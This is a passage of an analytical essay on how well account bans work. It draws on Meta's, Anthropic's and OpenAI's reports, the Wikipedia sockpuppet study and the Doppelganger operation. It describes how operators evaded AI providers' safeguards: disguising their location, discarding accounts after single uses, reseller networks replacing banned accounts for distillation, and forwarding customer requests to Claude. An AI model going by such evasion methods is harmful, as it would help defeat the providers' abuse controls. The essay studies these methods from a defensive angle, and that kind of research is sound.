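However, Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025 defines precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, only in terms of content, not accounts. About one in ten of the posts and other items that Meta removed that quarter should have stayed up. Applying the 9% error rate to the 1.1 billion accounts would imply that Facebook wrongly banned almost 100 million in three months, and there is no basis for that. The error rate for mass registrations is probably far lower, because a million registrations from one address are much easier to judge than the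 meaning of a joke. It might well be higher for accounts that Facebook bans after months of ambiguous behaviour.

In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), an outside assessor judged the company's enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021 to be fairly stated in all material respects. This is some evidence that Meta calculates its numbers the way it says it does, but it covers only one quarter and does not show that Meta is counting the right things. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has agreed to examine how the company disables accounts for the first time. Meta also disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the false positives from its automated enforcement.

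### When the account holder is a customer

Mass-registered accounts bring Facebook no money, so it loses nothing by removing them. The evidence suggests that Meta has been much slower to ban the accounts of advertisers, who do bring in money.

In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation that drew on internal Meta documents. According to PPC Land, the documents showed that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. PPC Land also reports that Meta charged suspected fraudsters higher rates and required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser.

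One can work out what such a threshold implies. Let H be the harm from leaving one fraudster in place, C the harm from banning one honest advertiser, and p the probability that a given advertiser is a fraudster. Banning does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

An advertiser who is 95% likely to be a fraudster is 19 times as likely to be a fraudster as to be honest, so a company that waits for 95% certainty before banning is acting as if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster keep advertising. If Meta had 1,000 advertisers who were each 90% likely to be fraudsters, it would ban none of them, and about 900 fraudsters would keep advertising to avoid wrongly banning about 100 honest businesses.

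That might be defensible if a ban ruins a small business and a typical fraudster does little damage before someone stops him. Nicole Pruess, who teaches advertising technology, asked whether Meta could lower the threshold without catching legitimate businesses. But much of the harm from a fraudulent advertisement falls on the people it deceives, while the platform loses fees whenever it bans an advertiser, so the company has reason to set the threshold higher than is best for the public.

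Meta says publicly that scams are bad for its business. In a December 2025 statement, it said they "undermine trust in our entire advertising ecosystem" and reported that users' complaints about scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Complaints may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people stopped reporting them. Meta also plans to get more of its advertising revenue from advertisers whose identity it has verified.

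Other outlets have reported similar findings to Reuters'. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta allowed advertisers between 8 and 32 strikes for financial fraud before banning the account, a rule that VAB cites. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Major AI Crackdown on Facebook, Instagram Scams* (2026) mentions reports that some large advertisers had collected more than 500 violations without any action against them.

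The strike rule doesn't support VAB's inference that Facebook should have banned far more than 3.5 billion accounts in 2025. Strikes protect advertisers who are already running campaigns. A stricter rule for them would matter a great deal to the people they defraud, but it would barely change a total that consists largely of accounts removed soon after registration. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres that year, equal to about 0.3% of the fake-account total, yet each of them could do far more harm than a spam account that lasted ten minutes.

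### Operators and returns

The totals count accounts, and they can't be used to work out how many people or groups were behind those accounts. If every spammer had a million accounts, like the one in Schultz's example, 1,100 attacks would account for all the removals in the fourth quarter of 2025. If each operator had 100 accounts, there would be 11 million operators. A ban policy that works against one of these populations could fail against the other. Linking accounts and suing their owners might achieve a good deal against 1,100 large operators, but with 11 million small ones, Facebook would have little choice but to rely on automatic checks.

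The totals also don't show how many banned operators came back, and operators who return make the totals larger. An operator who keeps 1,000 accounts running, replacing each one when it is banned after a day, adds about 90,000 to Facebook's count every quarter. If the first bans deterred that operator for good, the count would include only the original 1,000.

Meta must have some of the information that would settle this. Schultz mentions that its systems compare new registrations with signals from fake accounts it has already removed, so it could publish the share of each quarter's bans that matched an earlier one. That share would be a minimum, since it would miss returning users who had changed enough to avoid being recognised. Meta announced in October 2026 that it had strengthened its detection of banned users who create new accounts, but The Tribune's account of the announcement, *Meta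 acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026), gives no number for this. Meta does give figures for individual cases. Its threat report for the second half of 2026 describes removing about 9,000 assets belonging to one terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on the company's platforms.

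## AI providers' reports of banned accounts

An AI provider can see what a banned user asked its model to do, so its reports can describe account operators, and sometimes what they did after a ban, in detail that Meta's totals lack.

### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Facebook removes about 11 million fake accounts a day.

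| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

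The rates are approximate, because Anthropic rounds its counts and some appeals probably concern bans from the previous period.

Anthropic does not explain the jump. It had widened its stated grounds for a ban, but too early for that to be a good explanation. It mentioned only violations of its usage policy when it published its counts for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It added its terms of service and its rules on supported countries in the report for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), when it banned only 1.45 million accounts. Perhaps the company did not enforce the additional rules widely until 2026. It may also have faced a wave of mass registrations, or simply had many more users, but it gives no number of active accounts to compare the bans with.

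The number of appeals per ban hardly changed, though a wave of mass registrations should have lowered it. Someone who has registered thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal when he loses them. Compared with the previous half-year, there were about 10 million more bans, 346,000 more appeals and 40,000 more successful appeals. If the earlier kinds of ban continued at the same level and with the same results, users appealed about 3.5% of the additional bans, and nearly 12% of those appeals succeeded. This suggests that the additional bans affected many ordinary users, perhaps including people whom Anthropic wrongly identified as being in a country it does not serve. But people running mass-registered accounts could also have automated their appeals, or Anthropic's reviewers could have become more lenient.

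The 42,000 overturned bans are roughly a minimum for the number of mistakes, since some wrongly banned users never appeal. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, there would have been 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably much too high, because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal.

### Operators who returned to OpenAI

OpenAI's threat reports count networks instead of accounts. According to the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024. Some networks have many accounts and others very few, so this number is not comparable with Anthropic's.

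One of the 40 is a Russian covert influence operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News". Its operators, who seem to have been a marketing company, tried to sway public opinion while hiding who they were. OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2024 and had to ban a new set of its accounts in 2025. The new accounts wrote for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before, which must have made the operators easier to recognise.

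But the operators had changed their methods. In 2024 they had used ChatGPT to make an unusually large number of images. Now they rarely asked it for any and used other companies' AI tools to make videos. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also found that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI had published reports on it. The bans and publicity seem to have changed how the operation worked without ending it. By January 2025, three months after OpenAI's first report, an AI-generated newsreader was appearing on the operation's TikTok channel.

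The operation's main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025. The bans may not be the reason, because OpenAI now believes it overestimated the operation's reach in 2024. It had based that estimate on partnerships with British websites, some of which later research showed were probably fictional.

The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains two more cases of this kind. In one, OpenAI banned the accounts of STORM-2035, an operation with likely links to Iran, in August 2024 and banned it again after it returned. The earlier accounts produced material for X, Instagram and several websites, while the comments from the new ones appeared only on X. A typical post got between 150 and 350 views and no likes.

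The other case is "High Five", which wrote thousands of short comments praising the Philippine president. OpenAI connected it to a commercial marketing company. OpenAI inferred from what it calls technical and behavioural indicators that the operators tried several times to get back in after the first bans. It doesn't give the number of attempts or say how long each lasted. A company that does this work for a client has a reason to keep trying, since it presumably loses the income if it stops.

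OpenAI also reports that scam centres "very often" try to restart after a disruption, with some changes to their behaviour. It gives no figure, and one can't calculate a return rate from its cases because OpenAI can't distinguish operators who have quit from those who have learned to avoid detection. Suppose it banned 40 networks and caught ten returning. The other 30 might all have given up, or 20 might have given up and ten returned unnoticed.

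OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, but its reports also can't show how many people this block keeps out, because people who never get an account don't appear in reports about banned ones. Determined operators can get past the block. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who got in by disguising their location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian group that did the same.

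### Operators who carried on elsewhere

A banned operator can also move to another provider. In 2024 OpenAI banned an actor behind an operation it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic exposed an influence operation on its own service, and OpenAI used details Anthropic had published to connect that operation to the same actor.

The sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ban pushed the actor to the other service, because the actor may have been using both all along. OpenAI finds more and more operators who combine several AI models, and a ban by one provider would remove only one of their tools. Either way, neither company could have followed the actor from one service to the other using only its own records.

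Sharing information across companies helps for the same reason. OpenAI began two of its other investigations after receiving leads from Meta, which had seen the operators' social media accounts. In another case, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which linked the account to a group that security firms were already tracking.

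An operation may also lose its AI provider but keep the accounts it uses to reach the public. OpenAI gave the name "Nine—emdash Line" to a network, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts, but the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found that some of its X accounts were still active. X later suspended many of those accounts.

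In June 2026 OpenAI reported that an X account from another Chinese operation had posted images that "Nine—emdash Line" had shared earlier. OpenAI considers the overlap too weak to establish a connection, though it could mean the same people were still at work. Most of the original network's posts had received little or no response, so any harm the ban prevented would be hard to detect.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case partly from the operator's side. In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

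The user's documents described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It also ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers, which requires no account with any provider. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But the campaign continued, and in November OpenAI found accounts posting the same images under a corrected version of the Japanese hashtag. The posts attracted almost no attention, and none of the campaign's videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views.

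OpenAI knew about the progress report only because the user still had an account at the end of October. If OpenAI had banned him after the first request, the campaign would presumably have gone ahead in the same way, and OpenAI would have known less about it. This is a reason to sometimes delay a ban when the user has other tools. The reason is much weaker when the user depends on the account because they have no comparable model.

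A provider's ban disrupts an operation even less when AI plays a small part in it. The Russian group that OpenAI banned in August 2026 had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed research institute with a website full of academic articles. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled had been copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT hadn't written the articles, and banning the accounts did not remove them.

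### Accounts that nobody meant to keep

OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking user who was developing malicious software called "ScopeCreep". The user opened a ChatGPT account, held one conversation about one small improvement to the program, then abandoned the account and opened another without waiting for a ban.

Such an operator loses nothing from a later ban, because the account has already served its purpose. In the turnover model, the operator then chooses the lifetime L, and the provider could shorten it further only by catching the account during its only conversation. A higher registration price would still matter, because the operator pays it for every conversation. A hundred improvements would cost $20 at the earlier invented price of 20 cents per account, but $5,000 at $50 per account.

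OpenAI still found the accounts through its general search for malicious use. The developer had pasted code and error messages into ChatGPT, which exposed details of the servers that controlled the program. The developer distributed the program from a public code repository, disguised as a popular aid for video games, and OpenAI got the hosting company to remove it. OpenAI thinks the removal may have limited the damage, in which case the records of what the developer pasted into ChatGPT were more useful than the bans.

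Another malware developer, described in the October 2025 report, used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across many conversations. This developer would have lost more from an early ban than the first. OpenAI banned both, so discarding accounts did not keep the first developer from being discovered, but nobody knows how many others have used this method successfully.

Finding all of an operator's accounts takes time, even after the provider detects misuse. After detecting an espionage campaign that used its models, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. Meanwhile, the operators could presumably keep using any accounts it hadn't found yet, and the first bans may have warned them. Waiting to ban all the accounts at once would have avoided that warning but left the known accounts working for longer.

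### The distillation campaigns

The largest documented case involves companies that allegedly copied Anthropic's models through distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic considers it a violation of its terms when competitors secretly distill its model Claude.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the accounts also violated its regional restrictions.

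The average is about 670 exchanges per account, but use varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, it averaged more than 3,400 exchanges per account. Early bans would have mattered because the average account was used so heavily. If Anthropic had closed every account after 100 exchanges, the laboratories would have needed 160,000 accounts to conduct the same number of exchanges.

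Banning accounts this early is difficult because individual requests can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any customer might write. The prompt looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore often had to link the accounts before it could see a reason to ban them.

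Anthropic's evidence linking the accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax included network addresses, information attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic claims it traced them to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that request data from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

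Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently still had plenty of working accounts.

### Resellers

According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

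Replacing banned accounts is an ordinary business expense for a reseller, which passes it on to customers in the price of the service. Customers may not notice a ban, because the reseller can send their requests through another account, and they don't need to know how to open an account or avoid detection. Anthropic can drive up the price by banning accounts faster, but to cut off a particular laboratory it has to disrupt the whole network or recognise the laboratory's requests whichever account they come from.

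Anthropic doesn't say how long the reseller's accounts lasted, but its ban totals allow a rough calculation. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Suppose the network held 20,000 accounts throughout those months. Even if every one of Anthropic's bans had fallen on this network, its accounts would have lasted

20,000 / 7,900 ≈ 2.5 days

on average. If a tenth of the bans fell on it, they lasted 25 days. Anthropic doesn't give the dates when the network was this large, and some of these networks' accounts were with cloud companies that also sell access to Claude, so the calculation gives only an idea of the scale.

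As with Facebook's totals, a few operators could have run many of the accounts Anthropic banned. If those 20,000 accounts had lasted one day each, replacing them would have added about 3.6 million bans in half a year. Three resellers replacing accounts at that rate would come close to Anthropic's count for the first half of 2026.

In response, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts and shared evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that fraudulent applicants had exploited most often.

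### After the February accusations

According to Anthropic, Moonshot was using Claude again within months. *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, a Free Press Journal article based on Bloomberg reporting, describes the new allegations. Between May and July 2026, Moonshot allegedly conducted more than 23 million exchanges with Claude, nearly seven times the number Anthropic had attributed to it in February. It allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

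Anthropic made these allegations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report covering activity since December 2025. It now accused seven Chinese laboratories. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the largest campaign was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges in the same three months. At its peak, over 3,500 accounts conducted nearly three million exchanges a day.

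| Campaign | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, reported in February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Moonshot's share of these | hundreds | over 3.4 million | over 3,400 |
| Moonshot, May–July 2026 | 5,380 | over 23 million | about 4,300 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million a day | about 860 a day |

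At Alibaba's peak, an account conducted more exchanges in one day than the average account in the February case did in total. The number of fraudulent accounts can therefore be a misleading measure of how much material a provider loses. A provider could halve the number of fraudulent accounts and still lose more material if each remaining account conducted enough additional exchanges before its ban.

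Moonshot and DeepSeek also seem to have changed their methods. Anthropic says they forwarded live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used the answers as training data. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. These requests are presumably harder to identify than the repetitive prompts in the February case, because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons.

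MiniMax allegedly ran its own reselling service through an undisclosed shell company. SenseTime allegedly trained its models on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, so it needed no account with Anthropic.

The bans and the stricter verification may still have limited how much the laboratories took, and part of the increase may only mean that Anthropic had become better at finding such campaigns. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, has said that stopping the practice completely is very hard but that slowing it down is worth the effort. He added that some organisations, including Moonshot, create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. His remarks appear in *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on a CNBC report.

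Klein also alleges that Moonshot used Anthropic's newest model without permission in developing Kimi K3, which attracted wide attention in July 2026 for performing nearly as well as some of the most advanced models. If he is right, the bans may have delayed Moonshot but did not stop it from getting useful material. A laboratory can keep the answers it has collected even after its accounts are banned.

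Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of Anthropic's September report and opposed distortions and smears, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories. In its February announcement, Anthropic also used the campaigns to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy it had long supported. It says other companies confirmed some of its findings, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their own models. But outsiders can't check the account records that supposedly link the campaigns to particular laboratories. Anthropic could observe the replacement accounts directly, so its claim that someone replaced the banned accounts is easier to believe than its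 claim about who ordered the work.

### Stolen accounts

An operator can also use someone else's account. Adevărul reports that underground markets sell compromised accounts for AI services, as well as stolen payment cards that could pay for new accounts. A thief who has a customer's API token can use the model at the customer's expense.

A provider loses more by banning a stolen account than a fraudulent one, because the ban would cut off a paying customer, perhaps one whose own product depends on the model. It makes more sense to cancel the stolen token and issue the customer a new one. Either way, the thief loses access and has to steal or buy another account.

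Malware is one source of stolen logins. ScopeCreep, for example, was designed to collect passwords and login tokens from victims' browsers. If providers make new accounts harder to get, stolen accounts will probably become more valuable, especially those whose owners have already passed an identity check.

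## Studies of banned users and networks that return

Meta and the AI providers choose which returning operators to describe, and outsiders can't check the companies' account records. Wikipedia keeps a public record of accounts that its moderators have traced to the same owner, and anyone can look up what those accounts edited. Niverthi and colleagues used this record for what they call the first data-driven study of ban evasion.

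### How the Wikipedia study pairs accounts

In March 2021 Wikipedia listed 19,395 groups of sockpuppets. The researchers merged groups that shared accounts, which left 18,707, each belonging to one person or organisation and containing about eight accounts on average.

Wikipedia doesn't label an account as the replacement for a banned one, so Niverthi and colleagues inferred replacements from dates. They paired a banned account with a later one from the same owner if none of the owner's other accounts had been banned or opened in between. Suppose Wikipedia bans account A on Monday and account B on Tuesday, and their owner opens C on Wednesday and D on Thursday. The method pairs B with C and leaves A and D unpaired.

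This gave 32,661 pairs. Some owners returned many times, so the researchers analysed only the earliest pair in each group, which left 8,551.

If no groups were dropped for other reasons, about 46% of the groups contained a pair. In the rest, the owner had opened every known account before the first ban, so there was no return to study. Groups with at least one pair had nearly four pairs on average, which suggests that people who evade one ban often evade several. A list of sockpuppets leaves out anyone who had a single account, lost it and left, so 46% is not the share of banned users who return.

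A pair also doesn't prove that the new account replaced the old one, because the owner may have had other accounts running the whole time.

### Who came back

For comparison, the researchers used 55,027 banned accounts that Wikipedia had not classified as sockpuppets. The table gives the median for each kind of account.

| | Banned, no known successor | Evader's banned account | Evader's next account |
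|---|---|---|---|
| Time active | 4 hours | 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Edits | 3 | 15 | 6 |

Before their bans, the future evaders had typically edited seven pages and left seven hours between edits, while the other banned users had edited one page and left three minutes. The evaders also swore less and were less likely to have an offensive username. Someone who has worked on seven pages for 18 days has more reason to come back than a vandal who makes three edits in an afternoon and may not care about losing the account.

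But part of the difference may come from how Wikipedia detects returning users. An account with three edits gives moderators very little to compare with a later one. If its owner returned, moderators would probably treat the new account as unrelated, and the researchers would count the owner among those who stayed away. People with long editing histories are easier to recognise when they return, so they are probably overrepresented in the pairs.

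Half of the evaders had opened the new account within four days and 20 hours of the ban, although the delay had a standard deviation of 255 days. The turnover model's formula, L/(L + D), gives a rough estimate of the disruption. With an account lifetime L of 3.5 days and a delay D of 4.8 days, an evader who kept returning in the same way would have a working account roughly 42% of the time.

But the new accounts edited faster. Six edits in a cycle of 8.3 days is about 0.7 a day, compared with about 0.8 a day during the life of the first account. Combining medians this way can mislead, but the figures suggest that a ban can leave a user without an account more than half the time and still hardly reduce the total number of edits.

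In 31.8% of the pairs, the new account lasted longer than the banned one. These accounts used more restrained language than the other new accounts but were even more likely to edit the same pages as their predecessors. Some users had apparently learned from the ban to be less conspicuous while pursuing the same interest. The true share of new accounts that outlast the old ones is probably higher, because the data exclude accounts that nobody had caught by March 2021.

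Niverthi and colleagues also left out banned users who opened a new account and then behaved well. Wikipedia might reasonably regard those cases as successes.

### Recognising a returning user

The researchers trained simple statistical classifiers for three tasks and measured performance on two of the tasks by AUC (area under the ROC curve). AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen account from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

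A classifier predicted which banned users would return with an AUC of 0.78. Nearly all of its predictive power came from editing history, which alone gave an AUC of 0.72. The language of the edits alone gave 0.56, and when the account was created and banned predicted no better than guessing. The test set contained 2,555 accounts, reportedly with 120 other banned users for each future evader. If both figures are right, it contained only about 21 evaders, and the true AUC could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

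Wrongly predicting that a banned user will return does little harm, because Wikipedia has already banned the account. A moderator would only spend time watching for a new account that never appears.

Early detection carries a higher risk of flagging honest newcomers. A classifier that used an account's first three edits to distinguish returning evaders from honest newcomers reached an AUC of 0.85. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a classifier with this AUC can catch about 44% of evaders while flagging 5% of honest newcomers. The test data had about 57 honest accounts for each evader, so out of 100 evaders and 5,700 honest newcomers, it would flag 44 evaders and 285 honest newcomers. About seven in eight of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

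Niverthi and colleagues advise moderators not to punish anyone only because they suspect evasion. They want detection tools to support human moderators in egregious cases, and warn that strict automated enforcement can discourage newcomers.

The last task was to match a known evader's new account with the banned one. For each new account, the classifier ranked about 50 recently banned accounts by how likely each was to be the predecessor. The researchers scored these rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each correct account ranked first, 1/2 for each ranked second, 1/3 for each ranked third, and so on. The classifier scored 0.97, compared with about 0.09 expected from random ordering, and ranked the correct account in the top five 99% of the time.

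This result is impressive, but the task was easier than the one a platform faces. The right answer was always among the 50 candidates, whereas Wikipedia's records contained over 1.3 million banned accounts. The new account was also already known to belong to an evader. And Wikipedia's moderators had already connected every pair in the data, presumably often because the accounts behaved alike. A classifier that relies on the same similarities may do no better than the moderators when an evader's new account doesn't resemble the old one.

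For the same reason, the classifiers' scores can't be used to estimate how many evaders escape. According to Niverthi and colleagues, Reddit said in 2020 that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. To count the other 90%, Reddit must have recognised them in some other way, probably from account information that it doesn't show to moderators. If so, the figure leaves out evaders whom Reddit also missed, and moderators identified less than 10% of the total.

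If Wikipedia's moderators did no better, the 8,551 pairs would represent about a tenth of the users who returned and misbehaved, though there is no particular reason to think the two sites are alike in this. Whatever the share, the evaders missing from the data will tend to be the more careful ones.

### Early suspensions on Twitter

Unlike Wikipedia's evaders, spammers usually expect to lose accounts. In *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011) studied seven months of spam on Twitter and identified more than 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended for disruptive activity, or about 5,000 a day.

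The researchers also collected 80 million tweets from spam accounts, a crude average of roughly 70 per suspended account. Some accounts may have sent tweets that the researchers did not collect. Even so, Twitter typically seems to have suspended accounts after they had already sent a good deal of spam. Suspensions that late matter little to an operator who needs only a few dozen messages from each account.

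Twitter also tried a sweep, suspending the stock of merchants who sold Twitter accounts in bulk. Some of the same researchers were studying these merchants by 2013, and right after the suspensions they placed new orders with the ten sellers who had the largest stockpiles. Of the 14,067 accounts they bought, 90% were already unusable (Boing Boing, 2013).

This would have multiplied the price of a working account by about ten for a buyer who couldn't get replacements. One merchant said that every seller had lost all their stock and nobody knew what Twitter had done. Because the researchers ordered immediately after the sweep, the 90% measures how much stock the sweep destroyed, not how long the sellers took to rebuild it. In the turnover model, a sweep has a lasting effect only if the service can repeat it or make new registrations harder.

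### Doppelganger

Organised groups can often survive bans that would discourage a single person, because they have paid staff and a reason to continue. Doppelganger, which Meta first reported in 2022, is one of the longest-running examples. Meta calls it Russia's most persistent covert influence operation and attributes it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. Meta also links the operation to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded.

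According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the operation had changed by late 2024 and was trying to run large numbers of crude advertisements, mainly aimed at Germany, France and Israel. Each had a little text over a picture and no link to a website. Meta reports that its automated systems typically blocked the advertisements before anyone saw them.

In late January 2026 these attempts suddenly stopped. They resumed in March with the same methods but a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May the operation went back to targeting France and Germany. Meta doesn't say why the attempts stopped in January. The bans may have exhausted the operation for a while, but its operators could equally have lost funding for a month or been planning the Hungarian campaign.

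Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger started several smaller campaigns. Meta removed 21 accounts and pages, with about 1,300 followers, that the Social Design Agency had aimed at the European Union and Ukraine. It removed another 51 that ANO Dialog had used to influence Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. ANO Dialog's Facebook pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400.

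Meta argues that steady pressure forces the operators to keep changing and so lowers the quality and reach of their campaigns. The crude advertisements fit this description, since hardly anyone saw them. The Armenian campaign fits it less well. Its operators created local media brands and AI-generated people whose faces stayed consistent across photographs and videos. With 51 accounts and pages, they gained followers, which the large operation never did, though some of those followers may have been fake. Blocking the large operation may therefore have pushed its operators towards smaller, better-made campaigns.

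The people behind a network can also keep operating after their organisation closes. Another Russian network that Meta removed involved individuals with suspected ties to the Internet Research Agency, which closed in 2023.

### What an operation loses with its accounts

An influence operation can usually register new accounts, but replacing the old accounts' followers is harder. This is the main reason to think bans gradually weaken a network even if it always comes back.

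Suppose a fraction q of an operation's followers find it again after each ban, and it gains g new ones before the next. If this goes on, the audience just before each ban settles at

A = g / (1 − q)

A hypothetical operation that starts with 10,000 followers, keeps 30% of them after each ban and gains 500 between bans would have 3,500 at the second ban, 1,550 at the third and eventually about 714. If it kept 90%, it would settle at 5,000. The result depends heavily on q, the share kept, which an operation can raise by telling its followers elsewhere where to find the new account. Faster bans lower g, the number gained between bans, by leaving less time to attract people.

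Some networks in Meta's report had far more to lose than others. One network, run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians, had 38 accounts and pages, and about 184,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages. Another Russian network promoted the "International Burke Institute", whose operators OpenAI also banned. It had 24 accounts and pages, and its pages had only about 200 followers.

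An operator loses little from an early ban, though the ban prevents more than a later one would. Meta says that one Iranian operation began addressing English speakers in the summer of 2025, and that Meta disrupted it in the last quarter of that year, before it could build an authentic audience. An operation like this has little to regain when it returns. So does one that buys its audience through advertisements, as Doppelganger mostly tried to do, so losing followers gives it no reason to stop.

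Some operators also prepare for bans. A second Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, kept accounts in reserve so that its brands would last longer. In Colombia, a terrorist organisation spread the same radio programmes through many accounts and websites, so closing any one of them didn't stop the broadcasts.

### A terrorist organisation tries to come back

Meta's most detailed account of repeated removals concerns another terrorist organisation, which operated mostly from Syria, Iraq and nearby countries and tried to rebuild its presence on Facebook and Instagram in 2024 and early 2025. Its members coordinated through other companies' messaging services and used them to direct followers to new accounts, which is one way to raise q.

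In December 2024 Meta removed about 1,100 of the organisation's "assets", which include pages and groups as well as accounts. In February 2025 several specialist teams spent two weeks on the organisation and removed about 4,300 more. Further rounds followed, and the total for 2025 and early 2026 was about 8,900. If that total includes the February removals but not the December ones, Meta removed about 4,600 assets in all the later rounds, only slightly more than in those two weeks.

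This could mean that the organisation was shrinking or that Meta's automated systems were catching more of its accounts. The 8,900 covers only the planned rounds, which Meta calls Strategic Network Disruptions. Between rounds, automated systems also removed returning accounts, and Meta doesn't publish a separate count of those. As these systems improved, they would have left fewer accounts for the specialists to find, even if the organisation was opening as many as before. The number of accounts Meta removes also depends on how hard it looks, so the increase from 1,100 to 4,300 is not good evidence that the organisation grew.

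Meta offers more direct evidence that the removals hurt the network. It observed members complaining that their daily work had become harder, and some who hadn't yet lost their own accounts wanted to move the network off Meta's platforms. This is what one would expect if repeated bans wear people down. But Meta selected these remarks and doesn't say how common they were. It also doesn't report how long the returning accounts lasted or how many people they reached, which would be better measures of decline.

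If those members did leave, they probably went to another service. Meta says the organisation returned because enforcement changes on other platforms had displaced propaganda networks that were well established there.

### Do bans displace abuse or wear it down?

Meta's report states that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," but also that disruption raises an adversary's costs. Both can be true of the same ban, because an operation that moves elsewhere may arrive with fewer followers and less money. Measuring how much bans reduce abuse overall requires knowing what would have happened without them, which a list of removed networks can't show.

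Researchers have come closer to an answer by studying bans that affected many people at once. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) examines Reddit's decision on 29 June 2020 to prohibit hateful content and immediately close about 2,000 forums. Reddit let the forums' users keep their accounts, so researchers could follow the same people before and after the change.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger banned forums between January and March. They compared the change in these people's behaviour with the change among other Reddit users over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of events that influenced both groups equally. It would fail if something other than the closures had affected only the users of the banned forums, which was quite possible because the closures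 came during the George Floyd protests.

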